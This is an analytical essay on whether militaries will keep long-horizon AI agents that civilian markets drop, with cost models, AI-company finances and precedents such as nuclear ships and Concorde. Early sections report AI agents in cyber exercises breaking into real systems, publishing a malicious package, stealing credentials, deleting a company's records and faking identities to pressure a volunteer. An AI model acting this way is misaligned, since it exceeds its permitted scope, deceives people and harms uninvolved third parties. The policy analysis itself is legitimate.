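# Whether militaries will keep advanced AI capabilities that civilian markets give up

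## The claim and what would count as evidence for it

The US armed forces and American businesses get their most capable artificial intelligence from the same few companies. One forecast is that this shared market will split, with civilian buyers dropping some AI capabilities as too expensive or too dangerous and armed forces keeping them because an edge over an opponent is worth more to an army than to a bank or a hospital. The main candidate is the long-horizon agent, an AI system that uses software tools to pursue a goal through many steps, for hours or days, with little human input. Such an agent usually runs on a frontier model, one of the most capable general AI models available at a given time.

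Civilian use of these agents was still growing in December 2026, so nobody can yet observe a split between military and civilian use. The claim is a forecast that if civilian markets give up such a capability, militaries will keep it and run it under weaker scrutiny than a civilian owner would have faced.

### An agent at work in a network

The US Army has plans for something close to the pure case. Its cyber branch, Army Cyber Command, wants software agents that move through computer networks on their own and disable what they find there. *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle 2026) described the program, ECHOTRIBBLE, from leaked documents. Public records add some detail. *US Army picks a bid for ECHOTRIBBLE* (Stanciuc 2026) reports that the tool "must operate with minimal human oversight", including on systems with no outside connection. In one example from the program's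 slides, the software starts on a single laptop, searches the local network, and copies itself to each machine it finds (a Windows PC, an Apple desktop and an iPad) in a version suited to that machine. Companies submitted 65 white papers, and on 8 October 2026 the Army and its partner organization picked one bid, with the contract still to follow.

ECHOTRIBBLE is a plan, so the evidence on what such an agent would cost and what it could break into comes from tests of commercial models. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on a simulated corporate network that takes 32 steps to take over. Drawing on AISI's figures, Bowley (2026) reports in *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?* that the best run of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 completed 22 steps in about ten hours for about $80. AISI found that Anthropic's later model, Mythos Preview, completed all 32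 steps in 6 of 10 attempts. Mythos Preview cost five times as much per token (a fragment of text that a model reads or writes), so a run of the same length would cost about $400.

These are small sums for an army or a bank. The expense grows with the difficulty of the task and the number of agents. AISI found that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. If a doubling adds five points, a rise of twenty points takes four doublings, or sixteen times the money. With hundreds of agents running around the clock, the bill becomes large, though nobody has published one for a military operation of this kind. The Army's buyers already worry about it. DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs* (2026) reported that one of the Army's product managers asked vendors in August 2026 how they would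 keep token costs down.

Better evidence of damage comes from Anthropic's published assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into real systems during cybersecurity exercises. The prompts described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Each run lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository from which most Python software comes. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

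AISI had its own incident in July 2026. Agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organizations in 10 of 122 runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. AISI had deliberately left internet access on and had switched off the developers' cyber filters. One agent invented online identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

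The people affected had no part in any of these exercises. Externalized harm is damage from a failure that falls on people other than the organization that deployed the system, and much of the argument depends on who has to pay for it. The incidents are weak evidence of how often a fielded agent would go wrong, since the models ran without the filters that ship with commercial products. A military hacking agent might well run without them too, because a filter that blocks cyberattacks would also block its mission.

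### Four claims in one

The forecast bundles together four claims that can fail separately.

1. *Withdrawal*: civilian sellers or buyers cease to offer or use a capability because of cost, liability, safety policy or regulation.
2. *Retention*: armed forces continue to run or develop the capability after that.
3. *Currency*: the retained capability stays at the frontier and does not age into a relic.
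4. *Oversight*: outside checks and safety culture are weaker in military hands than they were in civilian use. Safety culture means the shared habits and incentives that decide whether an organization reports, heeds and corrects hazards.

The retention claim presupposes the withdrawal claim, and the currency claim presupposes the retention claim, so confidence in all of the claims together has to be lower than confidence in any one of them. Someone who gave each claim a 70 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, would have to give all four together about 24 percent. The oversight claim differs from the others because a version of it could be true today, without any withdrawal. Evidence that the Pentagon supervises its agents poorly would be worrying in itself, but it wouldn't show whether civilians will abandon theirs.

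A military that kept an abandoned AI product running without improving it would soon have an outdated one. Researchers often measure agents by their time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a set success rate, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, estimated that time horizons in software engineering had been doubling about every 4.2 months since late 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that pace, the newest models would have a time horizon about seven times as long as that of a model frozen a year earlier.

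The US military currently keeps its AI up to date by buying what civilians buy. Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026) reports that Cyber Command, the joint command for military operations in computer networks, was piloting commercial models in 2026 and building systems that let operators switch between them. If the civilian market for a capability disappeared, the supplier might have no reason to keep improving it, and someone else would have to pay for the research that civilian customers now finance.

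### Why civilians might give a capability up

Civilian markets can give up a capability in four ways. The simplest is that the tokens, and the staff to check the work, cost more than the result is worth to the buyer. Judging by the prices of single runs, this seems a weak general explanation, at least for network agents, though it could hold for the hardest tasks.

Liability can lead firms to give up a capability because they fear paying for harm to others, while regulation can force them to. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor from the Knight First Amendment Institute, gives examples of both from self-driving cars. Tesla faces lawsuits over its driving software. Cruise, a robotaxi company, lost its license and fell behind its rival Waymo. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, partly because of its safety failings. Narayanan and Kapoor expect markets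 to select against poorly controlled AI in much the same way, but they explicitly exclude military AI from their analysis. Cruise went under while Waymo kept selling driverless rides, so evidence that civilian markets have given up a capability has to cover a whole market, not just one firm.

The remaining route is a developer's own safety policy. In April 2026 Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected defenders because of its skill at exploiting software flaws (discussed in Verma and Tkeshelashvili, 2026, *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*). Its successor, Mythos 5, was also available by invitation only, while Fable 5, a sibling model with safety filters, went on general sale, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. This falls short of withdrawal, because the restriction applied from the outset and the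 invited defenders included civilians, but it does show a company declining sales for safety reasons.

The reason civilian markets give up a capability affects what a military can do next. A military can outspend civilian buyers who were put off by cost, and the law shields governments from many of the lawsuits that deter companies. Legislators often exempt defense from rules for civilian technology. The EU's AI Act, for example, does not cover systems used exclusively for military purposes. A developer's safety policy is harder to get around, because the developer may apply it to the military too. Terms in which a supplier forbids certain uses of its model are called vendor use restrictions. *Military AI as ‘Abnormal’ Technology* (Sullivan, 2026) recounts how the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a national security risk over such terms in February 2026.

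Military capabilities that never had a civilian market should not count as evidence for the claim. Sullivan, a law professor at West Point, describes the Israeli systems Lavender and Habsora, which select people and buildings to strike and helped the Israeli military go from identifying 50 targets a year in Gaza to 100 a day. Such software never had a civilian market, so an army's use of it is ordinary military development. Counting it as retention would make the forecast true by definition.

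ECHOTRIBBLE falls on both sides of this line. A private firm that disables a stranger's computer commits a crime, so that function has no lawful civilian market. The ability to work through a network unattended for many hours does have a market, because companies pay to have their own defenses tested. This general ability is therefore the only one that civilian markets could give up and militaries could keep.

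### From budget request to contract

The US Department of Defense has also used the name Department of War since September 2025. Its funding passes through stages, and the amount can differ greatly from one stage to the next.

The president sends Congress a budget request for the fiscal year that begins on 1 October. Congress then passes an authorization act, which sets policy and approves programs, and a separate appropriation, which provides the money. If Congress misses the October deadline, it usually passes a stopgap law that holds spending near the previous year's level and generally bars new programs. Congress can also provide one-time money outside annual appropriations through reconciliation, a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate. Once the department has money, it signs contracts, and the amount it legally commits to a contract is called an obligation.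 The Treasury pays out the cash later.

Cyber Command's request for fiscal 2027 illustrates the first step. It asked for $138 million for a program named "AI for Cyber Operations", compared with $5 million the year before, according to ExecutiveGov (2026). Breaking Defense (2026) reported that part of the purpose was to bring agentic AI into operations. A request that large is good evidence of what the command wanted, but separate records are needed to show what Congress granted and what the command then bought.

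Contract announcements can also mislead by giving a ceiling, which is the most the government may spend, rather than the amount it has committed. According to Sullivan, the Pentagon signed contracts "worth up to $200 million each" with Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic in mid-2025. The four ceilings total $800 million, but that figure doesn't show how much the Pentagon committed. The most useful figure for testing the retention claim would be a yearly obligation of funds to maintain a product the vendor no longer sells to anyone else.

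### What the evidence can and cannot settle

Economic theory can identify the conditions under which a military would keep a capability that civilian markets give up, but not whether those conditions hold. Technologies that civilians abandoned and militaries kept are historical precedents, but there is a risk of remembering only the cases that fit the claim.

Records of present use describe the starting point. In August 2026, DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to ‘hunt’* reported that the head of Army Cyber Command said of his agents that, for now, "humans are all responsible for risk". Strategies and budgets show intentions. According to Just Security, the US cyber strategy includes a pledge to "rapidly adopt and promote agentic AI" for network defense and disruption. Records of present use can also reveal possibilities the forecast leaves out, such as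 that criminals can keep a capability in use without help from lawful buyers or militaries. UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* (2026) describes an agent that chose its own targets and launched exploits after a single prompt from an attacker.

Contracts and written rules show who may set limits on a system, but not whether anyone enforces them. Knowledge of the system itself comes from test and evaluation, which means gathering and judging evidence of how it performs before and after fielding. Ideally the results feed an assurance case, which consists of a claim that the system is acceptable, the evidence for that claim, and the argument linking the two. That argument is hard to complete for long-horizon agents. Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release checks had not warned of misbehavior as severe as Mythos 5's.

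The most direct confirmation of the forecast would be a model, or a mode of running one, that a company has withdrawn from civilian sale but still maintains for a defense customer. AISI's configuration, with the filters off, doesn't qualify because it was never sold commercially, although it was available to a government body and closed to the public. A frozen copy on a military server would be evidence that the military had kept the capability, but also evidence against the capability staying up to date. The customer matters more than the operator because a US government memo, as Just Security has described, invites private firms into offensive cyber operations, and a contractor running an agent for the Pentagon is not evidence of a civilian market.

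Continued growth in civilian sales would be evidence against the forecast, as would militaries dropping the capability for the same reasons as civilian users. A lack of public examples would be weaker evidence, because a contract to keep supplying the military could be classified. Civilian withdrawal should be visible, since companies usually tell customers when they retire a product.

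## Economic reasons a military might keep what a market drops

The economic case that militaries will keep AI that markets drop combines two arguments that were originally about how fast AI spreads. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that markets penalize companies for AI they can't control, while Sullivan argues that militaries face very little penalty for it. A business and an army could therefore agree on how often a long-horizon agent fails and still make opposite decisions about using it.

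### Why markets punish unreliable AI

Narayanan and Kapoor write in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that "poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense." They expect companies to be constantly tempted to let AI carry out larger tasks from start to finish, because human checks slow the work. But a company that removes the checks knows less about what its agents are doing and finds it harder to intervene. Narayanan and Kapoor think this risk will hold most companies back, and that regulation will add to the pressure.

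Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence is the record of four self-driving car companies. Waymo reportedly deployed cautiously and volunteered information about its safety, while Cruise expanded more aggressively and Uber's unit had a notoriously lax safety culture. Narayanan and Kapoor believe these different attitudes to safety contributed to Waymo's success and the failures of Cruise and Uber. Tesla's outcome was still undecided when they wrote.

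Four companies are a small sample, and a public authority took away Cruise's license, so its case reflects regulation as much as the market. Narayanan and Kapoor don't claim that markets reward safety on their own. They list industries, including steamboats, mining and meatpacking, in which companies competed by cutting corners because other people bore the costs of accidents and customers had little means of judging safety. By their account, this ended once regulation made companies bear those costs. Their argument about AI therefore holds only to the extent that courts and regulators make civilian owners of AI pay for its failures.

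The argument also implies a milder outcome than civilian withdrawal, because a company whose agents make expensive mistakes can keep the agents and control them better. Narayanan and Kapoor describe several ways to do this without a person approving every step, such as limiting a system's access to what its task requires, stopping it automatically when it crosses a preset limit, and using simpler, more reliable AI systems to monitor more capable ones. If they are right, civilians would be more likely to stop running agents unsupervised than to stop using them altogether.

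Narayanan and Kapoor left military AI out of their analysis because it involves classified capabilities and "unique dynamics" that they thought needed separate study.

### Why a military may escape the punishment

Sullivan addressed that exception in March 2026, arguing that three things weaken the usual restraints on a new technology when the buyer is a military.

One reason is rivalry. Doctors are slow to use AI tools, partly because they prefer methods they know and partly because they may be liable if a tool harms a patient. Uncertainty about how useful AI will be also makes them wait. Commanders have to plan for what an opponent might field, and the same uncertainty makes them hurry because the opponent may find out first. The Pentagon's AI Acceleration Strategy officially adopts this reasoning, treating delay as a greater risk than imperfect AI.

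The losses from a failed military system also tend to fall on others. Taxpayers pay for weapons projects that never work. Civilians in a war zone can suffer even when a system does what its makers intended. The law of armed conflict requires an attacker to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage of each strike separately. Software that finds many more lawful targets can therefore raise the total number of civilian deaths without any strike breaking the law.

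Sullivan thinks militaries also lack correction from outside. When a chatbot invents a legal citation, a judge notices, and job applicants can sue over a hiring tool that discriminates. After an airstrike, it may be impossible to establish who was in the building. Secrecy rules keep the records from outside researchers, and the government can invoke the state secrets privilege to keep evidence out of court. Military researchers traced about half of the incidents of civilian harm between 2007 and 2012 to misidentified targets, which Sullivan cites as a sign of how often judgment goes wrong. It is also evidence that a military can sometimes study its own errors, even if outsiders can't.

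Sullivan writes about why militaries adopt AI quickly. The claim that they will keep it also assumes that the same pressures stop them from giving it up. This seems reasonable for rivalry, since an army that drops a tool its opponent still uses is in much the same position as one that never adopted it. The argument about cost is less certain, because an army that uses a tool for years has more time to learn how much the tool's failures hurt its own side.

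### A rule for deciding

A simple formula puts the two arguments together. A civilian buyer deploys an agent if

v − c − s·p·L > 0

where v is the value of the work, c is the cost of running the agent, p is the probability of a serious failure, L is the harm such a failure does, and s is the share of that harm that the buyer has to bear. The product p·L is the expected harm, meaning the average over many uses.

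A military adds a term r, for the value of not falling behind a rival, and may have a smaller s:

v + r − c − s·p·L > 0

In the formula, r represents rivalry and a low s represents externalized harm. Secrecy has no term of its own, but it can keep s low by preventing victims from proving their case, and it can lead a military to underestimate p.

The following example uses invented numbers in arbitrary units. The agent is the same for both buyers and fails in 5 percent of uses.

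| | Civilian buyer | Military |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the work (v) | 400 | 400 |
| Value of keeping up with a rival (r) | none | 200 |
| Running cost (c) | 150 | 150 |
| Expected harm (p·L = 0.05 × 10,000) | 500 | 500 |
| Share of harm borne (s) | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Harm borne (s·p·L) | 400 | 100 |
| Result | −150 | +350 |

The civilian buyer gives the agent up and the military keeps it. Rivalry accounts for 200 of the 500 difference between their results, and the military's smaller share of the harm accounts for the other 300. Either factor alone would be enough here for the military to keep the agent. Without a rival, its result would be +150, and if it bore as much of the harm as the civilian buyer, its result would be +50.

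If the military had to bear all 500 of the expected harm, its result would be −50, so the agent in this example does more harm than it is worth, even counting the full advantage over a rival. The military keeps it only because other people bear 400 of that harm.

Small changes can bring the civilian buyer back. Lowering the failure rate from 5 percent to 3 percent raises the buyer's result from −150 to +10. A change in the law that cuts the buyer's share of the bill to less than half also makes the result positive. Cheaper computing would not bring the buyer back, because even if the agent cost nothing to run, the buyer would only break even.

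Only much larger changes would reverse the military's decision: a failure rate above 22.5 percent, a running cost above 500, or a military share of the harm above 90 percent. The two buyers therefore decide differently while the failure rate is between about 3 and 22.5 percent. Both use agents below that range, and neither does above it.

These exact limits come from invented inputs, but the pattern is general. As agents become safer, harm matters less to both buyers, leaving rivalry as the only difference between them. If agents become steadily more reliable, the gap between civilian and military use should therefore narrow, unless developers keep releasing agents for new and riskier tasks.

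The formula leaves out very large disasters. A company can't pay more than it owns, so the share of the harm it bears shrinks once the damage exceeds its assets. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that a large enough company might do catastrophic damage before its lax attitude to safety put it out of business. For disasters on that scale, a civilian owner may be no more careful than a military one.

### Militaries pay for failure too

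The weakest assumption in the example is that the military bears only a fifth of the harm. An army whose tools fail can lose the mission and its own soldiers. Suppose the agent plans supply convoys, so the army bears most of the harm and s is 0.8, as it was for the civilian buyer, and a failure does 15,000 in damage because lives are at stake. The result is then 400 + 200 − 150 − 600 = −150, and the army has as much reason to give up the agent as the business had.

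Brave1, one of Sullivan's own cases, shows the difficulty. This defense technology accelerator, backed by Ukraine's government, invites foreign companies to test their weapons at the front. If a weapon fails, Ukrainian soldiers and civilians suffer the consequences. That harm is external to the foreign manufacturer, but many of the victims are the Ukrainian army's own people, so the army has good reason to stop using a weapon that gets them killed. It may keep testing because it would otherwise face Russia with fewer weapons, but then the motive is rivalry rather than the fact that others bear the harm.

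Unreliability can also turn the benefit of rivalry into a loss, making r negative in the formula. An army that comes to depend on an agent and then sees it fail in a crisis may be worse off than if it had never had one. A hacking agent that makes a mistake can reveal to an opponent that someone is inside the network, and the attacker can then lose access that took months to gain.

These objections narrow the forecast but don't refute it. A military has the most reason to keep a risky agent where its failures hurt outsiders and a rival is likely to have one too. Offensive work in foreign networks, the purpose of the Army's ECHOTRIBBLE program, fits that description. Maintenance, medical care and logistics fit it poorly, because the armed forces are among the first to suffer from failures there. If armed forces gave up unsupervised agents for logistics but kept them for attack, that would support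 the economic argument. If they kept them everywhere, another explanation, such as institutional habit, would become more likely.

### Who would pay for the next model

The comparison so far assumes that the agent exists and that someone keeps it up to date. Developing a frontier model has a large fixed cost, which is the same however many people use the model. If civilians stopped using it entirely, the military would have to pay that whole cost itself.

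Anthropic's operating expenses give an idea of the amounts. They were $17.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $10.6 billion in the second. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports these figures from *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (Anthropic, 2026), which the company filed as it prepared to sell shares to the public in late 2026. Four quarters at the third-quarter rate would come to about $70 billion.

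The Pentagon's 2025 contracts with Anthropic and three other developers had ceilings of $200 million each. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic spent that much in about a day, so all four ceilings together would have covered its spending for a little over four days.

The comparison exaggerates the problem, because $70 billion is the cost of running a whole company, including serving its customers. It also includes about $8 billion, annualized, in non-cash charges for a donation matching program. A narrower measure is spending on compute, the processing capacity that AI companies buy or rent. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, more than half of it on research and development and less than a third on serving customers (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). Research computing therefore cost Anthropic at least $4.4 billion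 in six months, over twenty times the ceiling of one Pentagon contract.

The bill is also growing fast. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. A government that took over in 2028 would face a different bill from one that took over in 2026.

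Civilian customers pay for most of this. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $17.0 billion, almost enough to cover its operating expenses. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reported that more than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 a year, and about 250 brought in more than $10 million. If the Pentagon had spent its entire $200 million in that quarter, it would have supplied about 1 percent of the revenue. Investors have covered much of the rest. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, reported that they put in $65 billion in a single round in May 2026. They invested because they expected civilian sales to keep growing.

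These accounts also weaken Sullivan's claim that the four parallel contracts prove the military will accept losses that no business would. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in one quarter and kept expanding. Militaries may well tolerate failure more than companies do, but the contracts are poor evidence of it.

### Three outcomes after civilian withdrawal

Once fixed costs are considered, a positive result from the formula no longer guarantees that a military will have an up-to-date agent. Three outcomes are possible.

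The state could pay for continued development. This would make sense if the benefit from each use, multiplied by the number of uses, exceeded the fixed cost. In the invented example, each use is worth 350 to the military, so if development cost 1,000,000 a year, the military would need at least 2,858 uses a year to justify paying for it alone. Agents that work through thousands of networks might be used that often, but an agent for rare and delicate operations probably would not. Governments sometimes pay for things that fail this test, especially if they fear that a rival is about to get ahead.

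The military could spend less by continuing to run the old model. Training produces a large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how a model behaves. Anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can run the model without paying for further research. But suppose that after some years defenders have learned to block the old agent, so that its work is worth 200 instead of 400, and that it no longer offers any advantage over a rival. The military's result is then 200 − 150 − 100 = −50, and the agent is no longer worth running. How long the old weights remained useful would depend on how fast the military's opponents improved.

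The capability would probably lapse if the military had only used the model through the developer's servers and nobody paid to keep them running. It could also lapse if a government planned to take over development but Congress did not fund the work before the researchers found other jobs.

The forecast comes fully true only if the state funds the capability, because no other outcome keeps it at the frontier. State funding is also by far the most expensive outcome.

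The military would pay much less if civilians gave up only one way of using a model and kept buying the model itself. Suppose insurers refused to cover agents that run for days without supervision, but companies still bought the same models for supervised work. Civilian revenue would still fund research, and the military would pay only for extras such as a version without certain filters, software to manage long runs, and its own testing. Those might cost millions instead of billions.

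The forecast is therefore most plausible if civilian markets drop only a few capabilities, and do so because of liability, regulation or safety policy. It is least plausible if the whole market for frontier models collapses, because civilian customers would no longer fund the next model.

### Falling prices and unused computers

If civilians gave up a capability only because it cost too much, they could easily return to it once the cost fell. In a new invented example, an agent's work is worth 400, the agent costs 450 to run, and the buyer's share of the expected harm is 40. A civilian buyer would lose 90 by using the agent, but would gain 135 if the running cost halved. A military that also values keeping up with a rival at 200 would gain 110 even at the original cost, so it would have used the agent all along. However, it would have been the only user just until the running cost fell.

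Price cuts on new model versions and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters of 2026 by about $600 million, according to Nolan. Not all computing became cheaper, however. The company spent $5.0 billion in the third quarter on compute under short-term commitments, which it said cost much more than capacity under multi-year contracts. When demand exceeds supply, the price of a long computing run can stay high for a while even as models become more efficient.

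The developers' long contracts add to the pressure to keep selling. Anthropic has committed to spending about $895 billion, nearly all of it on compute and infrastructure, over a period that Rijo gives as the next two decades. Tully examined seven of the largest deals, worth $630 billion in total, and found that Anthropic could not cancel 70 percent of them by value. Kahn (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's customers, by contrast, can leave at any time.

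A company in this position has a strong reason to keep selling a product when demand is weak. It has to pay for the computers whether or not anyone uses them, so it gains from any sale that covers the remaining costs, such as staff and support. If demand fell, it would naturally cut prices, which would bring back some civilian customers. But if the data centers were still not full at low prices, the company would have an equally strong reason to look for a government willing to pay.

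### What a market correction would mean for defense

Two analyses consider how a sharp fall in AI investment would affect defense. Bego (2026), in *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment*, a paper for the London think tank Chatham House, describes a market where spending has run far ahead of income. The largest American technology companies spent at least $300 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025. Deutsche Bank estimated that the industry would have to make up a shortfall of about $800 billion by 2028 to recover its investment. Anthropic's growth in the six months after the paper's publication in April makes its income look like less of a problem than it did then, though its commitments have grown too.

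Bego expects AI companies to present themselves as strategic assets and turn to governments for money if commercial growth stops. Governments might come to see the companies as too important to fail and take over some infrastructure spending. This is the closest that either analysis comes to state-funded retention. But Bego adds that military demand is still too small to offset the industry's capital spending. Ordinary defense purchases would not be enough, so a rescue would require a political decision to protect the companies.

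Bego also describes an alternative to the forecast, in which investors could lose interest in the most expensive models and turn to cheaper ones, including models whose weights anyone can download. Chinese developers, whose open models are not far behind the American frontier, would be among those who benefit most. An army would not need to preserve a capable model itself because it could download one for free. Companies, criminals and rival armies could do the same, so the capability would not survive mainly in defense.

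Bego expects some military AI to survive a commercial collapse. Many defense products are mature and have little connection to giant data centers, so interest in them could outlast a loss of faith in large language models. This reasoning applies to drone targeting software, but it applies less well to long-horizon agents, which depend on the expensive general models that investors would be abandoning.

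Nextgov's *The AI bubble in Defense*, from November 2025, makes three predictions about what would happen if the bubble burst. Contractors might sell their products as "data analytics" instead of "AI", as companies did in the 1990s, when the term "AI" had a bad name. Defense organizations might take over basic research that companies had stopped funding, as US defense agencies did in the field's early decades. And contractors with less capital might concentrate on specific faults that make current models hard to use in defense. One project for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, for example, combines a language model with formal logic to explain regulations more accurately.

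The prediction about research bears most directly on the forecast, and Nextgov qualifies it heavily. The US government has the money, but its support for basic science has been weakening. Officials might also prefer to fund techniques that companies had already made popular. China, India or the Gulf states could fund the research first, and it would then survive without the US military.

If contractors relabel their products and work less publicly, a later search for military "AI agents" could find nothing even though the software is still running under another name. Tracking particular products and suppliers from one budget to the next would be a better way to check the forecast.

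Both analyses concern a fall in investment, which is different from customers giving up a product. Investors could lose a lot of money while businesses kept using agents every day. Bego compares the situation with the dot-com crash of the early 2000s, which left behind unused equipment that others could buy cheaply, although AI chips lose their value faster. A similar crash could make agents cheaper to run for several years, and civilians might then use more of them.

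## Technologies that stayed with militaries and how safely they were run

Armed forces have kept some technologies that businesses gave up, and nuclear-powered ships are the best-known example. Businesses have also become the main users of technologies that began as military projects, and armed forces have abandoned some expensive machines of their own. This section covers all three outcomes. Its cases are a few famous examples out of a great many, so they can show how armed forces come to keep a technology but not how often they do.

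### Nuclear ships

The first nuclear submarine, the US Navy's Nautilus, got under way on nuclear power in January 1955. Several governments then tried reactors in merchant ships. *A Review of Maritime Nuclear Reactor Systems* (Holbert, 2025) lists four such ships, not counting Russia's icebreakers.

| Ship | Country | Nuclear service | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savannah | United States | 1962–1970 | Retired after running at a loss |
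| Otto Hahn | West Germany | 1968–1979 | Converted to diesel when nobody would pay for new fuel |
| Mutsu | Japan | Sea trial in 1974, service in 1991–1992 | Converted to diesel after a radiation leak, protests and long repairs |
| Sevmorput | Soviet Union, later Russia | From 1988 | State-owned and close to retirement by 2025 |

The most detailed accounts are for Savannah, a demonstration ship that the US government built and chartered to a shipping company for one dollar a year. GAO's *Costs of Operating the Nuclear Merchant Ship Savannah*, a 1970 report by Congress's auditors, put the net cost at about $2.9 million a year, excluding depreciation and nuclear fuel. That was about $2 million more than the subsidy for comparable ordinary ships on the same route. Nearly all of the difference went on crew training ($300,000), a specialist shore staff ($409,000) and a servicing yard ($1,162,000),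 with no other ships to share these costs. Officials thought the yard could easily have served ten ships, which would have cut its cost to about $116,000 a year per ship.

The ship was a poor test of whether nuclear freight could pay. The American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear power at sea* notes that nobody had asked the designers to focus on economics, and they gave the cargo ship staterooms, a dance floor and a swimming pool. But Otto Hahn, a plain ore carrier, did no better. The Christian Science Monitor's *Last of the nuclear merchantmen* reported in 1980 that it cost five times what it earned and that refueling it would cost $28 million. The company that developed its propulsion system thought oil prices would have to triple before nuclear freighters made a profit.

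Public fear hurt civilian nuclear ships as much as cost did. Only about 30 ports in the world would admit Otto Hahn. Australia, Japan and New Zealand kept Savannah out, although the US government had promised to pay for up to $500 million in damage from a nuclear accident. When Mutsu first ran its reactor at sea, neutrons escaped through a gap in the shielding at 1.4 percent of full power. Westinghouse, the American reactor builder, had warned of this design fault. Protests by fishermen then kept the ship out of its harbor for about six weeks.

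The US Navy could spread its costs over many more vessels. By 1962 it had 26 nuclear submarines in operation and 30 under construction, according to World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear-Powered Ships*. Figures in *Department of Defense Appropriations for 1970*, a record of congressional hearings, show that one early nuclear class still cost 3.6 times as much per year to operate, excluding crew, as comparable diesel submarines in 1961, and about twice as much in 1970. The Navy paid the difference for an advantage that freighters don't need. A nuclear submarine can stay hidden for months, while a diesel submarine has to take in air to recharge its batteries, which can give it away.

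Nuclear shipping is the closest precedent for the forecast, but it was funded differently. The Navy had nuclear ships seven years before Savannah entered service and never depended on merchant shipping to pay for its reactors, so it lost nothing when the merchant ships failed. The Pentagon, however, depends on civilian customers to pay for frontier models. Civilians also kept using nuclear power on land. In 2003 the United States had 103 commercial power reactors, the same number the Navy was running. Shipping companies had given up only one use of the technology, much as companies might stop running agents unsupervised but keep buying the models.

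In the case of nuclear icebreakers, a civilian operator kept a capability that a military service turned down. Atomflot, part of the Russian state nuclear company Rosatom, operates Russia's icebreakers, which have lengthened the Arctic shipping season from two months a year to ten. It received a 40 percent state subsidy in 2011, which the government phased out by 2014. World Ports' *How the U.S. Coast Guard is Shaping the Future of Maritime Nuclear Power* reports that the US Coast Guard, a military service, studied a nuclear icebreaker and found that it would not be cost-effective. Like the submarines, Russia's icebreakers do a job that other engines do badly, and the state was willing to pay for it.

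### Supersonic flight

Concorde carried passengers at twice the speed of sound from January 1976 until October 2003. Britain and France spent well over £1 billion developing it, many times their first estimate, and only British Airways and Air France ever flew it in regular service. It had about 100 seats and used several times as much fuel per passenger as a jumbo jet. In 1973 the United States banned civilian supersonic flight over land because of the noise, and the ban ruled out many profitable routes. A crash near Paris killed 113 people in July 2000, and air travel slumped after the attacks of September 2001. The rising cost of maintaining an old fleet then brought the service to an end.

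Air forces kept short supersonic dashes but, like the airlines, mostly gave up long supersonic cruises. Most fighters can fly faster than sound for only minutes at a time because they burn fuel so fast, while Concorde could do so for most of an Atlantic crossing. Few military aircraft have ever matched that, and the US Air Force retired its Mach 2 bomber, the B-58, in 1970 after about ten years. The same distinction matters for AI. An army whose agents act alone for ten minutes between human checks has not kept long-horizon agents, even if its budget documents use the word "autonomous".

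Concorde's history also shows that civilian withdrawal can be temporary. An American start-up, Boom Supersonic, flew a test aircraft past the speed of sound in early 2025, and that June President Trump ordered the Federal Aviation Administration to lift the ban on supersonic flight over land.

### Chips and satellite navigation

Integrated circuits, by contrast, spread from government programs to the civilian market. In 1962 the US government bought practically every one made in the country, mainly for the Minuteman II missile and the Apollo spacecraft. Those orders let manufacturers learn to make the chips cheaply. The average price fell from about $50 in 1962 to under $3 in 1968, when the government's share of sales was little more than a third. Today the Pentagon accounts for a percent or two of the chip market. It can still pay for special products, such as chips that withstand radiation,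 but it has little influence over what the industry develops.

Satellite navigation followed a similar path, although the Pentagon, which began the Global Positioning System (GPS) in 1973, never gave up ownership. After a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed off course in 1983, President Reagan promised civilians free use of the system. The military deliberately degraded the civilian signal to an accuracy of about 100 meters until May 2000, but it suspended this during the Gulf War of 1991. American forces had run short of military receivers and bought thousands of civilian ones, and the Pentagon switched off the degradation so that its soldiers could use them.

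The military still has encrypted GPS signals that civilians can't use. In this common arrangement, everyone shares the basic technology and the armed forces keep a restricted version. The hacking agents tested without their usual filters fit this pattern well. As long as civilian use of agents keeps growing, chips and GPS are better precedents than nuclear ships.

### What militaries gave up

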